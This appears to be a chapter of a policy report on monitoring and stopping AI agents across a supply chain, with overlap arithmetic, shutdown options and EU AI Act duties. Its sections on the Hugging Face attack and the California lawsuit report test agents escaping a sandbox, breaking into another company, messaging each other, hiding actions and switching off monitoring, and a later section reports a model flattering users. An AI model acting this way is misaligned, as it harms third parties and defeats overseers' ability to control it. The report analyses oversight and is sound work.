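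Customers have good reasons not to let developers read everything. An insurer's prompts contain medical histories, and its instructions to the agent may reveal how it prices risk. The developer might sell to the insurer's competitors, or one day compete with it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that a retention requirement would conflict with many organisations' security obligations or their promises to the people they serve. Stored conversations can also be stolen, and a store of conversations from thousands of businesses would be an unusually attractive target.

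OpenAI's attempt at a compromise is Private Safety Processing, software that looks for patterns across a customer's stored requests. The requests stay on computers the customer controls or, in another version, on OpenAI's computers under encryption keys the customer holds. When the software finds something, OpenAI learns the type of activity and how serious it is. The customer gets the full alert and can decide whether to share more. OpenAI previewed the system in August 2026 and now lists it among its retention options, along with the extra storage requirements for customers.

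This is a sensible way to detect misuse without exposing every customer, but it has two weaknesses. The software still has to read the prompts, so customers have to trust that it sends back only what OpenAI says it does. And although a label such as "cyberattack, severe" may justify suspending an account, the developer needs the conversation to find out why the model helped, and a customer who was misusing the model on purpose is unlikely to hand it over.

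The balance also depends on who would be hurt. If someone uses a model to attack a hospital, the victims never agreed to a privacy arrangement between the developer and its customer, which is a strong reason to keep some records for a limited time. In the case of wrongful refusals by the insurer, however, the insurer already has the records and a reason to examine them, and the developer can learn most of what it needs from counts and a few anonymised examples. Sending every application to the developer would expose thousands of medical histories without showing which refusals were wrong.

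An anonymised count of refusals by age, town and diagnosis may still identify someone with a rare diagnosis. Broader categories would protect that person better, but they might hide a fault that affects only people with that illness.

### How much overlapping monitors catch

Since no company sees everything, an obvious answer is to have several of them monitor. Suppose that the insurer catches 70% of the agent's failures, the software firm 50% and the platform 40%. If the three monitors are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely, a failure escapes only when all three miss it:

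0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.09

Together they miss 9% of failures, although the best of them alone would miss 30%.

But companies in the same chain often rely on the same evidence. All three might judge the agent by the text of the application, for instance, and some wrong decisions leave no sign there because the applicant's form is out of date. If one failure in five is invisible to all three, and they perform as stated on the rest, the share they miss is

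0.2 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.272

This is three times as many failures as before, and close to what the insurer alone would miss if it had no blind spot. Part of the increase arises because each monitor now catches fewer failures overall. The insurer's, for example, catches 70% of the visible four-fifths, or 56% of all failures. But even if the monitors caught enough of the visible failures to bring their shares of all failures back to 70%, 50% and 40%, the three together would still miss 21.9%.

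The next table adds a fourth monitor that catches only 30% of the failures it is able to see.

| Monitors | Failures missed |
|---|---|
| Insurer's alone (70%), no blind spot | 30% |
| All three, independent | 9% |
| All three, blind to the same one in five | 27.2% |
| The same three, plus a fourth with the same blind spot | 25.0% |
| The same three, plus an independent fourth without the blind spot | 19.0% |

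Adding one weak monitor that uses different evidence brings the figure below 20%, which no number of extra monitors with the same blind spot could do. For the insurer, that monitor might be a medical underwriter who phones a sample of refused applicants. Similarly, an X-ray can reveal a sponge left in a patient when nurses have miscounted.

Extra monitors also produce extra false alarms. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and each of the three independent monitors wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. The chance that at least one monitor flags a given good decision is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. The companies would catch 91 of the 100 wrong decisions but would also have to look into about 582 good ones, so fewer than one alarm in seven would be real. Staff who keep finding nothing wrong may start to dismiss alarms, in which case the companies would catch fewer than 91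 of the wrong decisions.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, the models attacked another company. They were running as agents in an environment that was meant to be cut off from the internet, with some of the usual safeguards turned off so that the test would measure their full ability. The agents got online and broke into Hugging Face, the website that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI admits this in its technical report on the incident, which also gives the following dates:

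- Around 26 May, during earlier training, an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the cyberattack test, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July another alert led staff to discover that agents had taken administrator-level control of a piece of internal software. OpenAI took the software offline and resumed its cyberattack tests on 7 July.
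- Between 11 and 13 July agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in its own research systems.
- On 20 July OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in and told Hugging Face. It told the public the next day.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), its monitoring software used a language model to separate serious warnings from routine ones, and several serious warnings together revealed the intrusion. The company could tell that AI agents were responsible but not whose model they were using.

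Hugging Face's investigators then tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' filters could not distinguish someone studying an attack from someone carrying one out, and blocked the requests. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with open weights, and ran it on its own machines to keep the stolen passwords and other sensitive data in-house. This also meant that the model's developer could not see what Hugging Face was doing, and it could not have seen an attacker running the model the same way.

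OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The alert on 19 July was about activity that had played no part in the break-in, and OpenAI saw no connection at first. The next day its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these after the attack, and said that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Each company had part of the evidence, and they understood what had happened only after comparing it.

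OpenAI (2026), in its first public statement, said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That fits the alert of 19 July, but it gives too favourable an impression of OpenAI's monitoring, because by that date the break-in had been over for six days and Hugging Face had announced it three days earlier.

OpenAI is more candid in its technical report, where it accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant the messages between agents were. OpenAI had not been running the automatic review system from its products on these tests, and it reports that the system would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. The company tried this after the event, on records it already knew to be bad, so the result doesn't show how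 many false alarms the system would have raised during ordinary tests.

In this case OpenAI trained, hosted and used the models, so no contract separated the people who had the evidence from the people who needed it, yet the evidence still did not reach them in time. Unlike Uber's supervisors, who had rarely watched the recordings of their test drivers, OpenAI's staff did investigate the alert in June, but they decided that the run could continue. Giving one company all the data would have helped Hugging Face only if that company had also judged the data correctly.

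OpenAI now recommends that companies use several overlapping and independent controls for each security goal. The calculations above support this advice, provided that the controls are independent. In July, the victim, Hugging Face, had the most independent monitor, because it knew nothing about the test and so had no reason to assume that strange activity was part of it.

### California's lawsuit

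On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack and similar incidents. No court has yet ruled on the claims. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes several allegations about monitoring:

- In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped from the test environment and were misusing other companies' resources.
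- OpenAI assured the public that it supervised these tests constantly, although it lacked proper oversight and broke its own internal policies.
- OpenAI has told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about.

The first allegation overlaps with what OpenAI has admitted, since the company describes the alerts in June and early July. But admitting that a signal could have prompted an earlier response does not mean admitting that a careful company would have acted on it. Whether it would have depends on what the on-call staff knew on 27 June and how often such alerts had turned out to be harmless.

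California's complaint and OpenAI's report also differ on how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it, days after the attack. According to the report, OpenAI received its own alert first and then contacted Hugging Face. The complaint's account suggests that OpenAI's monitoring did not work at all, while the report's suggests that it worked late and caught something else. The difference may matter less than it seems, because in both accounts OpenAI had received relevant alerts weeks before.

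The figure of 80 means little without the number of tests, and it could cover anything from an agent that opened a forbidden web page to one that broke into another company. It also includes only the incidents that OpenAI noticed. Bonta says in the lawsuit that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If agents can do this, a company may have several monitors in place and still fail to monitor its agents.

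Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. The state is also seeking penalties of $2,500 for each violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical report and a separate independent one, both now public, and said it had notified the organisations affected, strengthened its safeguards and created a system for identifying and disclosing such behaviour. It also said it had cooperated constructively with the attorney general, which the complaint disputes. Even if other labs have the same problem, that wouldn't excuse OpenAI if it failed to act on alerts it had received, but it is a good reason for regulators to ask every lab how often it has lost control of its agents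 and how it found out each time.

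## What each company in the chain can stop

A company can stop only what it controls. The health insurer can turn off its own AI agent in minutes, but other insurers will keep using the same faulty model. The lab can withdraw its update from every customer, including those who had no trouble with it. Deciding who should stop a system therefore also means deciding how many customers the shutdown will affect.

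### From one action to every copy

The table runs from the narrowest stop to the widest. The speeds are rough estimates for a company that has already decided to act.

| Stop | Who can do it | How fast | Who else it affects | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel one action | Human operator, or the deployer's software | Seconds, if the action is still waiting | Usually nobody | Approve the action later |
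| Remove the agent's credentials | Deployer | Minutes | Other agents that share the login | Issue new credentials |
| Switch to manual work | Deployer | Minutes to switch, perhaps days to find enough staff | Applicants, who wait longer | Turn the agent back on |
| Suspend an account | Whichever supplier provides the account | Minutes | Everything that runs through the account | Reopen it, though the customer may have missed deadlines |
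| Return to an earlier model version | Developer for everyone; fine-tuner or deployer for itself, if it can still get the old version | Minutes to a day or so | Everyone who moves back, including users whom the new version suited better | Release the new version again |
| Remove a model from a platform | Platform provider | Hours | Everyone who uses the model there | Relist it |
| Withdraw a model everywhere | Developer, with the platforms' help | Hours to days for hosted models; impossible for open weights | Every deployer | Offer it again, though some customers will have left |

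Staff can cancel an action only before it takes effect, so someone has to build in a delay. If the insurer holds each refusal letter for a day, an underwriter has time to cancel it, but if the agent emails applicants immediately, the insurer can only send a correction.

Credentials are the passwords and access keys that let an agent into other systems, such as the insurer's database. Removing them works even if the model ignores instructions, because the database will reject its requests. But if three agents share one login, removing it stops all three, so staff may hesitate to do it. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in Sydney in November 2026 that every agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail. Even then, a company can cancel only the credentials it issued. The OpenAI agents that broke into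 Hugging Face had saved some of its login details, which Hugging Face had to replace.

Switching to manual work may take more staff than a company has. Suppose a large insurer's agent decides 300 applications an hour. If each application takes an underwriter ten minutes, replacing the agent would require 50 underwriters, and the insurer may have laid them off when it bought the agent. However, the fault lies in the refusals, so the insurer could let the agent keep approving people and send only the refusals to staff. If the agent refuses 12% of applicants, that is 36 an hour, which six underwriters could handle. This narrower stop would not catch applicants whom the agent wrongly approved or charged the wrong price.

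Suspending an account can affect far more people than the supplier expects, because the supplier usually sees only one account with a lot of traffic. If the software firm holds the account with the lab, a suspension would cut off every insurer that the firm serves. If the insurer holds it, the suspension may also shut down its customer service.

The narrow stops mostly belong to the deployer and whoever builds its application. Microsoft's guidance on sharing responsibility for AI makes customers who build on its cloud accountable for their applications' safety systems and for how they configure plugins, the add-ons that let a model use other software. Its *Code of Conduct* for customers of its AI services requires them to put strong technical controls on their applications' decisions and actions. This division is reasonable because Microsoft cannot know which of an insurer's letters should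 wait for approval. But if a customer builds no narrow stop, Microsoft may have only a wide one to use.

Returning to an earlier version is often the best of the wider stops because customers keep a working service, but someone must have kept the old version. The software firm fine-tuned the lab's new model separately, so it needs a copy of its own earlier version, and the lab must still be willing to run the model that version was built on. The old version may also have a security flaw that the update fixed.

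### Why nobody can recall open weights

A downloaded copy of an open-weight model runs without contacting the developer, so the developer can't shut it off remotely. If the developer deletes the files from Hugging Face, new users can't get them there, but existing copies keep working and their owners can upload them elsewhere.

The developer of an open model could ask people to stop using it, as a car maker does when it recalls a faulty car. But the developer often doesn't know who has the model, whereas a car maker usually has a list of registered owners. Changing the licence would affect only people who read and obey it. A remote off switch would not help much either, because anyone who runs the model can remove the switch from the surrounding software.

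A model's descendants, such as the 146 of IBM's Granite 3.1, make the problem worse. A full fine-tuned copy can run without the original. Some fine-tuners publish only a small file of changes, which is useless without the original, but anyone who has kept a copy of the original can still use the file.

Open weights give a deployer full control over stopping its own copy of the model. An insurer that runs the model on its own machines can turn it off without asking anyone, and no supplier can turn it off against the insurer's wishes. But once the weights are released, nobody can stop every copy at once, including copies that criminals are using. The developer can therefore stop everyone from using an open model only before releasing it.

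### What an hour of delay costs

The harm that a fault does before someone stops it is roughly

harm before a stop = harm per hour × (time to notice + time to decide + time to act)

If the large insurer's agent decides 300 applications an hour and wrongly refuses 2% of them, it harms six people an hour.

| Time from the start of the fault to the stop | People wrongly refused |
|---|---|
| Half an hour | 3 |
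| 8 hours | 48 |
| 72 hours | 432 |

Companies can waste effort on the wrong part of the formula. Suppose the 72 hours include 60 to notice the problem, 11 to get a decision and one to turn the agent off. Halving the time to notice would spare 180 people, while halving the time to turn the agent off would spare only three.

It is almost impossible for the insurer to stop the agent within half an hour if it relies on counting refusals. With a normal refusal rate of 10%, it expects 30 refusals an hour, with a standard deviation of about 5.2, so six extra in an hour could easily be chance. The excess takes about seven hours to reach three standard deviations, by which time the agent has wrongly refused 42 people. Reading the decisions is faster because one in six refusals is now wrong. An underwriter who rereads ten refusals at random has an 84% chance of finding at least one wrong one, and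 two underwriters could reread ten in under an hour. They would still have to judge whether any error they found was a one-off.

It isn't always clear which part of the delay was to blame. According to a Reuters report summarised in *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026), OpenAI's agents had been free for a week before the company noticed. At the insurer's rate, a week's delay would mean 1,008 wrongful refusals. But OpenAI's staff had investigated an alert in June and let the test continue, so better detectors alone would not have been enough.

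The formula also assumes that every hour is equally harmful, but an agent that deletes a database does most of its damage in the first minute. Harm can also continue after the stop. People the insurer's agent has already refused stay without cover until someone finds them and reverses the decisions.

A wide stop also does harm, mostly to people the fault never affected. If twenty insurers of this size used the faulty update, it would wrongly refuse 120 people an hour. Suppose the lab also had 5,000 other customers who were happy with the update, and each would lose $200 worth of work an hour if the lab turned the model off. The stop would then cost them $1 million an hour, or about $8,300 for each wrongful refusal prevented. That might be worth paying if the alternative is an uninsured stay in hospital. But if each insurer sent its refusals to six underwriters instead, preventing each wrongful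 refusal would take one hour of an underwriter's time.

This narrower solution works only if all twenty insurers know about the fault. The most useful first step for the lab or the software firm may therefore be to warn them, which stops nothing by itself but lets each insurer choose a narrow stop. If some insurers don't respond, or the harm is much worse than a wrongful refusal, the case for a wide stop is stronger.

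### A rollback and a cut-off customer

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company finished releasing the update on Friday the 25th and watched the reactions over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. OpenAI says the rollback took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable.

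OpenAI thus took about two days to notice the problem and decide what to do, and another day to act. The change on Sunday night is worth copying, because a quick partial fix limits the harm while the company works on a more complete one. OpenAI also missed an easier chance to act before the release, when some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The company went ahead because its formal tests and a trial with users had gone well.

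Stopping a model before release breaks nothing downstream, because nobody depends on it yet. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

OpenAI decided to stop supplying its models to Cursor, a popular programming tool that offered them alongside others, after Elon Musk's company SpaceX bought Cursor's maker. *OpenAI stops supplying AI models to SpaceX subsidiary Cursor* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI had no confidence that SpaceX would comply with its service agreements. OpenAI pointed to earlier breaches by Musk's companies and to Musk's admission under oath that one of them, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms.

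OpenAI told SpaceX on 29 August that it proposed to end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November, 75 days later. This was the longest notice the contract allowed, according to The AI Downside's *OpenAI Is Cutting Cursor Off From Its Models* (2026). Cursor has roughly a million paying users, according to the blog, which collects criticism of AI. Under the plan, those who relied on OpenAI's models would have to switch to a rival's or open their own OpenAI account and connect it to Cursor.

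A long notice period makes sense in a dispute about trust because it gives users time to adjust, but it would be disastrous in an emergency. A system that makes six wrongful refusals an hour would make 10,800 during a 75-day notice period. A contract between a lab and its customers therefore needs separate procedures for ending the relationship and for stopping immediate harm, each with its own conditions.

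The workaround also shows that a supplier may achieve little by cutting off the company in the middle. A programmer who connects a personal account can keep using the same OpenAI model inside the same tool. That is good for the programmer and does no harm if OpenAI's only concern is SpaceX. But if Cursor itself had a dangerous fault, ending its contract would leave many people exposed, and OpenAI would have to block a large number of separate accounts.

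### Brakes inside and outside the model

A stop also has to work while the model is running, perhaps against the model's own efforts. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its in-house models on 14 September 2026. The code would require these models never to resist correction or shutdown and to communicate in ways humans can understand, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). It would also count any violation as a failure, so an agent that finished its task by getting round a safeguard would have failed.

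The draft was open for public comment, and Microsoft had not yet trained any models on it. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the company planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year and use it to guide development from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told Reuters that the attack on Hugging Face was "a warning shot". Reuters reports that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack and sometimes tried to hide what they had done. Removing credentials one agent at a time would probably be too slow to stop a group like that.

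A month later, Nadella (2026), in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, argued that an authorised person should always be able to pause a model or shut it down mid-task, without depending on the model's cooperation. Nadella would treat a capable model like an employee with access to important systems, who may make mistakes or come under someone else's control even without bad intentions. In Nadella's view, the controls on what the model can reach and do must be outside the model, in keeping with a security principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to tamper with whatever enforces its permissions.

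Nadella's approach is the more dependable of the two for stopping a system. A model trained to accept shutdown will probably do so in ordinary cases, but the training may have failed in the model that most needs stopping. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model in use. Training is still useful because outside controls have gaps, and a model that looks for them may find one. According to California's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company has reported that some of its agents could turn off the monitoring they were under.

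The two approaches also cover different models. The draft code would apply only to models Microsoft makes, not to an OpenAI model that a customer uses through Microsoft's cloud. Controls outside the model could cover both, and Nadella wants them for open-weight models as well. His advice suits Microsoft, which hosts other companies' models and offers tools for monitoring and controlling AI systems, but an insurer with no Microsoft products would have the same reasons to follow it.

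Stopping an agent in the middle of a task can cause problems. If the insurer's agent is stopped after marking an applicant as refused in the database but before sending the letter, she may assume she is covered. Staff therefore need to know which steps the agent had completed. Nadella asks for a readable, tamper-proof record of every meaningful action, which would help staff deal with unfinished tasks as well as investigate. An agent that works in small, complete steps is also easier to interrupt safely.

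### False alarms

Some alarms will be false, and a company has to decide before it knows which. If *p* is the chance that the fault is real, *H* the harm that a stop would prevent and *C* the cost of stopping, expressed in the same units, stopping is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > *C*

The large insurer can send refusals to six underwriters for eight hours. This takes 48 hours of work and prevents 48 wrongful refusals if the fault is real. Even if there is only a one-in-four chance that the fault is real, it prevents 12 on average, at four hours of work each, which most people would accept. At the same odds, turning off the lab's model for everyone would cost about $33,000 per wrongful refusal prevented.

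Companies should therefore use narrow stops on weak evidence and keep wide ones for strong evidence or very serious harm. The insurer might let any clerk send refusals to staff but let only a manager close the whole application system. Staff who have often made unnecessary stops may also be slower to use the switch next time, an effect the formula leaves out.

Automatic stops can fail at a bad moment, as when the filters on commercial models blocked Hugging Face's investigators. Each block stopped only one request, but together they took away a tool the victim needed during an emergency. A provider could reduce this risk by giving known security teams a contact who can quickly lift a block.

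### When a supplier misuses the switch

A remote stop that can protect applicants can also give a supplier power over its customers. The supplier could suspend a customer to win a price dispute or to hurt a competitor. An outsider who broke into the supplier's systems could also use the remote stop.

The Cursor case shows how hard it can be to tell a good reason from a bad one. OpenAI gave a legitimate reason, and a supplier can fairly be cautious when a customer's sister company has broken the supplier's terms. But Kitson describes the decision as an escalation of a long conflict between Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and OpenAI sells its own programming tool. OpenAI may have acted out of both caution and rivalry, and it didn't need anyone outside the two companies to agree before it gave notice.

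Contracts can make it harder for a lab to abuse its power to suspend customers, while still letting it act quickly in an emergency. The lab could promise to suspend a customer immediately only for listed reasons, such as an attack in progress, and to give notice in all other cases. When it suspends immediately, it would have to use the narrowest stop that would work and give its evidence within a day. Someone independent could review the decision soon afterwards. The review wouldn't delay the stop, but a lab that expects to explain itself will be less tempted to invent an emergency.

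Deployers can also reduce the harm from a suspension by keeping a second model ready. Nadella advises against relying on a single model for any important outcome. An insurer with a second model may also be quicker to stop the first when something looks wrong, because it can keep operating. The second model has to be properly tested, however, and it costs money even in years when it isn't needed. Running an open-weight model gives the insurer the most protection from its suppliers, but then no supplier can step in if the insurer ignores a fault.

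### Who decides when to restart

It makes sense to give many people the authority to stop a system but only a few the authority to restart it. The person who stops a system often has only a suspicion, and waiting for proof would defeat the purpose. Whoever restarts it has more time and should have better evidence. An unnecessary stop wastes some hours of work, but a premature restart brings the harm back, possibly when everyone has relaxed.

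OpenAI's July tests show what can go wrong when the organisation running tests also decides whether to restart them. The company resumed the tests two days after discovering that its agents had taken control of internal software, and the break-in at Hugging Face began four days later. An outside reviewer might have asked whether the earlier warnings had the same cause, but might also have approved the restart if shown only what OpenAI's leaders had understood at the time. The reviewer would have needed access to the records as well as the right to refuse the restart.

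Nadella doesn't say who should approve a restart. A sensible arrangement would let any underwriter or clerk at the insurer stop the agent's refusals, but only a senior medical underwriter who doesn't answer to the sales department could decide when they resume. The software firm would supply the repaired agent and its test results but have no say in that decision, because it wants its product back in service. The tests should include the applicants whom the agent wrongly refused and new cases of the same kind, in case the repair works only on the examples that the firm used. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* describes RAMPART, a similar tool that the company already offers for security, which turns the weaknesses testers discover into tests that a company can repeat as its system changes.

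Each company should decide when to restart its own part. When the lab releases a corrected update, it has decided that the model is fit to offer again, but it hasn't tested the model on the insurer's applicants. The software firm has to repeat its fine-tuning and tests, and the insurer has to check the result. If the insurer's agent switched to the new version automatically, the lab would in effect decide when to restart the agent of a business it may never have heard of.

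Separating the two powers can also leave a system off for too long. A reviewer who gets blamed for a bad restart but no credit for a good one has an incentive to keep asking for more tests, while applicants wait and underwriters work late. The insurer could agree beforehand what evidence is enough and give the reviewer two days to accept it or say in writing what is missing. It could also restart the agent in stages, for example by letting it refuse people again but having staff reread every refusal for the first week. A repaired agent should refuse about 30 people an hour, so the rereading would take five underwriters.

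## How EU and US state laws divide oversight duties

The EU's AI Act gives duties to the lab, the software firm and the health insurer, while the newest US state laws deal almost entirely with the lab. The Act, which became law in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets strict rules for "high-risk" ones, which include assessing and pricing people for health insurance. The insurer's agent will come under the strict rules, but most of them do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed them in July 2026 and also changed the duties that companies in a chain have to one another.

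### Roles under the AI Act

The Act calls the company answerable for an AI product its "provider". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines the provider as whoever develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. In the insurer's case, the lab is the provider of the general-purpose model, the software firm is the provider of the high-risk system it built on that model, and the insurer is the deployer.

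The cloud platform's role under the Act is less clear. The Act has a role for distributors, which make an AI system available to others, but a platform that only hosts models may not count as one. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, comments in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) that real value chains are often far more complex than the Act's roles.

### What applies now

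The lab's duties already apply. The software firm and the insurer have until December 2027 to comply, or until August 2028 if the AI is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device.

| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Document the model and inform the companies that build on it (Article 53) | Lab | Since August 2025 |
| Assess and reduce the most serious risks, and report incidents (Article 55) | Lab, for its most capable models | Since August 2025 |
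| Design the system so that people can oversee it (Article 14) | Software firm | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 in regulated products |
| Correct, withdraw or disable a faulty system (Article 20) | Software firm | Same dates |
| Help whoever takes over as provider (Article 25) | First provider and its suppliers | Same dates |
| Oversee, monitor and suspend (Article 26) | Insurer | Same dates |
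| Monitor after sale and report serious incidents (Articles 72 and 73) | Software firm | August 2026 on paper, probably later in practice |

The duties in the last row, to monitor systems after sale and report incidents, concern high-risk systems, but the rules that say which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, an unofficial copy of the Act's rule on dates, shows that the postponement covers only the chapter that contains those definitions and the main rules for high-risk systems. The two duties are in another chapter, and the same site's *Article 73* still gives August 2026 as the starting date. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* doesn't list incident reports among the rules that authorities began to enforce in August 2026. A cautious software firm would start reporting now, though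 a regulator would probably struggle to punish one that waited.

If a high-risk system is on the market before the rules start, the Act will apply to it only once its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The software firm could sell its first agent to a private insurer in November 2027 and go on selling the same design for years without having to comply. Fine-tuning the agent again on a new version of the lab's model might count as a significant change, which gives the firm a reason to stay with the old version even when the new one is safer.

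### What the software firm will have to do

Article 14 requires the agent to be designed so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, notice when it behaves strangely, and override its decisions. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state". An agent stopped after marking an applicant as refused but before telling her is arguably not in a safe state, so the firm would have to design for that case. The firm can build these measures into the agent or tell the insurer which ones to put in place. The Act also calls for overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

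After the sale, Article 72 requires the software firm to collect and analyse data on how the agent performs throughout its life, some of it from deployers. This makes the firm responsible for comparing refusals across all the insurers it serves. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for the monitoring plan. It originally intended to make one template compulsory, but the amended Act lets firms design their own plans.

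Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and tell its deployers. In the Act's definitions, a withdrawal keeps a system from reaching new customers, whereas a recall also covers taking it out of service where customers already use it. If the software firm only withdraws the agent, the twenty insurers already using it can continue to refuse people.

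The firm must also report serious incidents to the national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A wrongful refusal of cover would count if it led indirectly to serious illness, for instance because the person put off treatment. Whether it would count otherwise is debatable. The Commission published draft guidance on reporting with the notice *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

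The firm could also break the rules by repairing the agent too quickly. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could make it harder to find the cause later. It can still switch the agent off. It should keep an exact copy of the faulty version, which it would need anyway to test the repair.

### What the insurer will have to do

*Article 26*, as reproduced on the European Commission's help site, requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, support and "authority". This duty falls on the organisation rather than the individual overseer. An organisation would seem to fall short if it assigns oversight to a clerk who needs a manager's approval to press the stop button, at least if nobody else on duty can give that approval.

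The insurer must monitor the agent according to the software firm's instructions. If it has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the firm and the authorities without undue delay. It doesn't need proof or anyone's permission to do this.

Insurers also benefit from an exception for financial institutions, which automatically meet the duty to monitor if they comply with the governance rules in EU financial law. These rules are older and more general, so a supervisor might accept good overall risk management without asking whether anyone rereads a sample of refusals. The exception mentions only monitoring, so the duty to suspend presumably still applies, but an insurer that monitors poorly will seldom find a reason to suspend.

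Two further duties should help applicants. The insurer must tell them that it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them, so they know what to complain about. It must also keep the agent's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that it controls them. An applicant who learns of the mistake after the lab has deleted its copy can therefore still expect a record of her case to exist.

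Health insurers also have to assess the agent's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. Under Article 27, the assessment must describe the human oversight and what the insurer will do if the risks occur, including how it will handle complaints. An insurer could use this document to set conditions for stopping the agent, such as a 20% rise in refusals, though the Act doesn't require a numerical threshold.

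### What the lab has to do

Article 53 mostly requires the lab to produce documents. The lab must describe how it trained and tested the model, and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If it releases the model openly, it can skip the technical documents unless the model is among the most capable. Article 53 doesn't require the lab to monitor what happens once customers start using the model.

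Article 55 adds duties, but only for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations (individual calculations). The lab must test such a model, including by attacking it, reduce the systemic risks it finds, protect the model from theft, and track and report serious incidents. These rules address Europe-wide dangers, such as large cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. An underwriting fault that affects a few thousand people would rarely qualify as a systemic risk.

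Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it can demand access to a model, fine a lab up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and request that the lab restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission says it will try technical discussions first.

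No single regulator supervises the whole chain. The Commission's AI Office supervises the lab's model, while national authorities supervise the agent and the insurer. If the lab had also built the agent, the AI Office would in most cases have supervised both, with an exception for systems that financial institutions provide. If a national authority suspects that the lab's model caused the refusals but can't get the information it needs to finish its investigation, it can ask the AI Office, which has up to 30 days to answer. Over 30 days, the agent would wrongly refuse another 4,320 people at the large insurer's rate of six an hour, unless someone had already suspended it.

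### Four responsibilities inside the lab

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models explains how labs can meet their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission says most developers of the most advanced models have signed it. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities for managing risk that every signatory must assign within its lab.

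| Responsibility | What it involves | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the lab manages systemic risk | A committee of the board |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to incidents | Senior executives, and the heads of research or product under them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the risk owners and checking their work | A chief risk officer who does not run research or product |
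| Assurance | Telling the board whether the whole arrangement works | Internal auditors, sometimes with outside help |

The aim is to keep the people who profit from a risky project from being its only judges. After the alert during OpenAI's cyberattack test in June, a monitor outside the research team might have asked harder questions. But the four labels don't specify whether that monitor could have stopped the test or only complained to the board, and a lab might reasonably choose either.

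The report also covers the money, staff, computing power and access to information that the lab must give to whoever has these responsibilities. Access to information may matter most, because a chief risk officer who sees only a monthly summary may be as badly informed as the surgeon Kaplan was about the injection.

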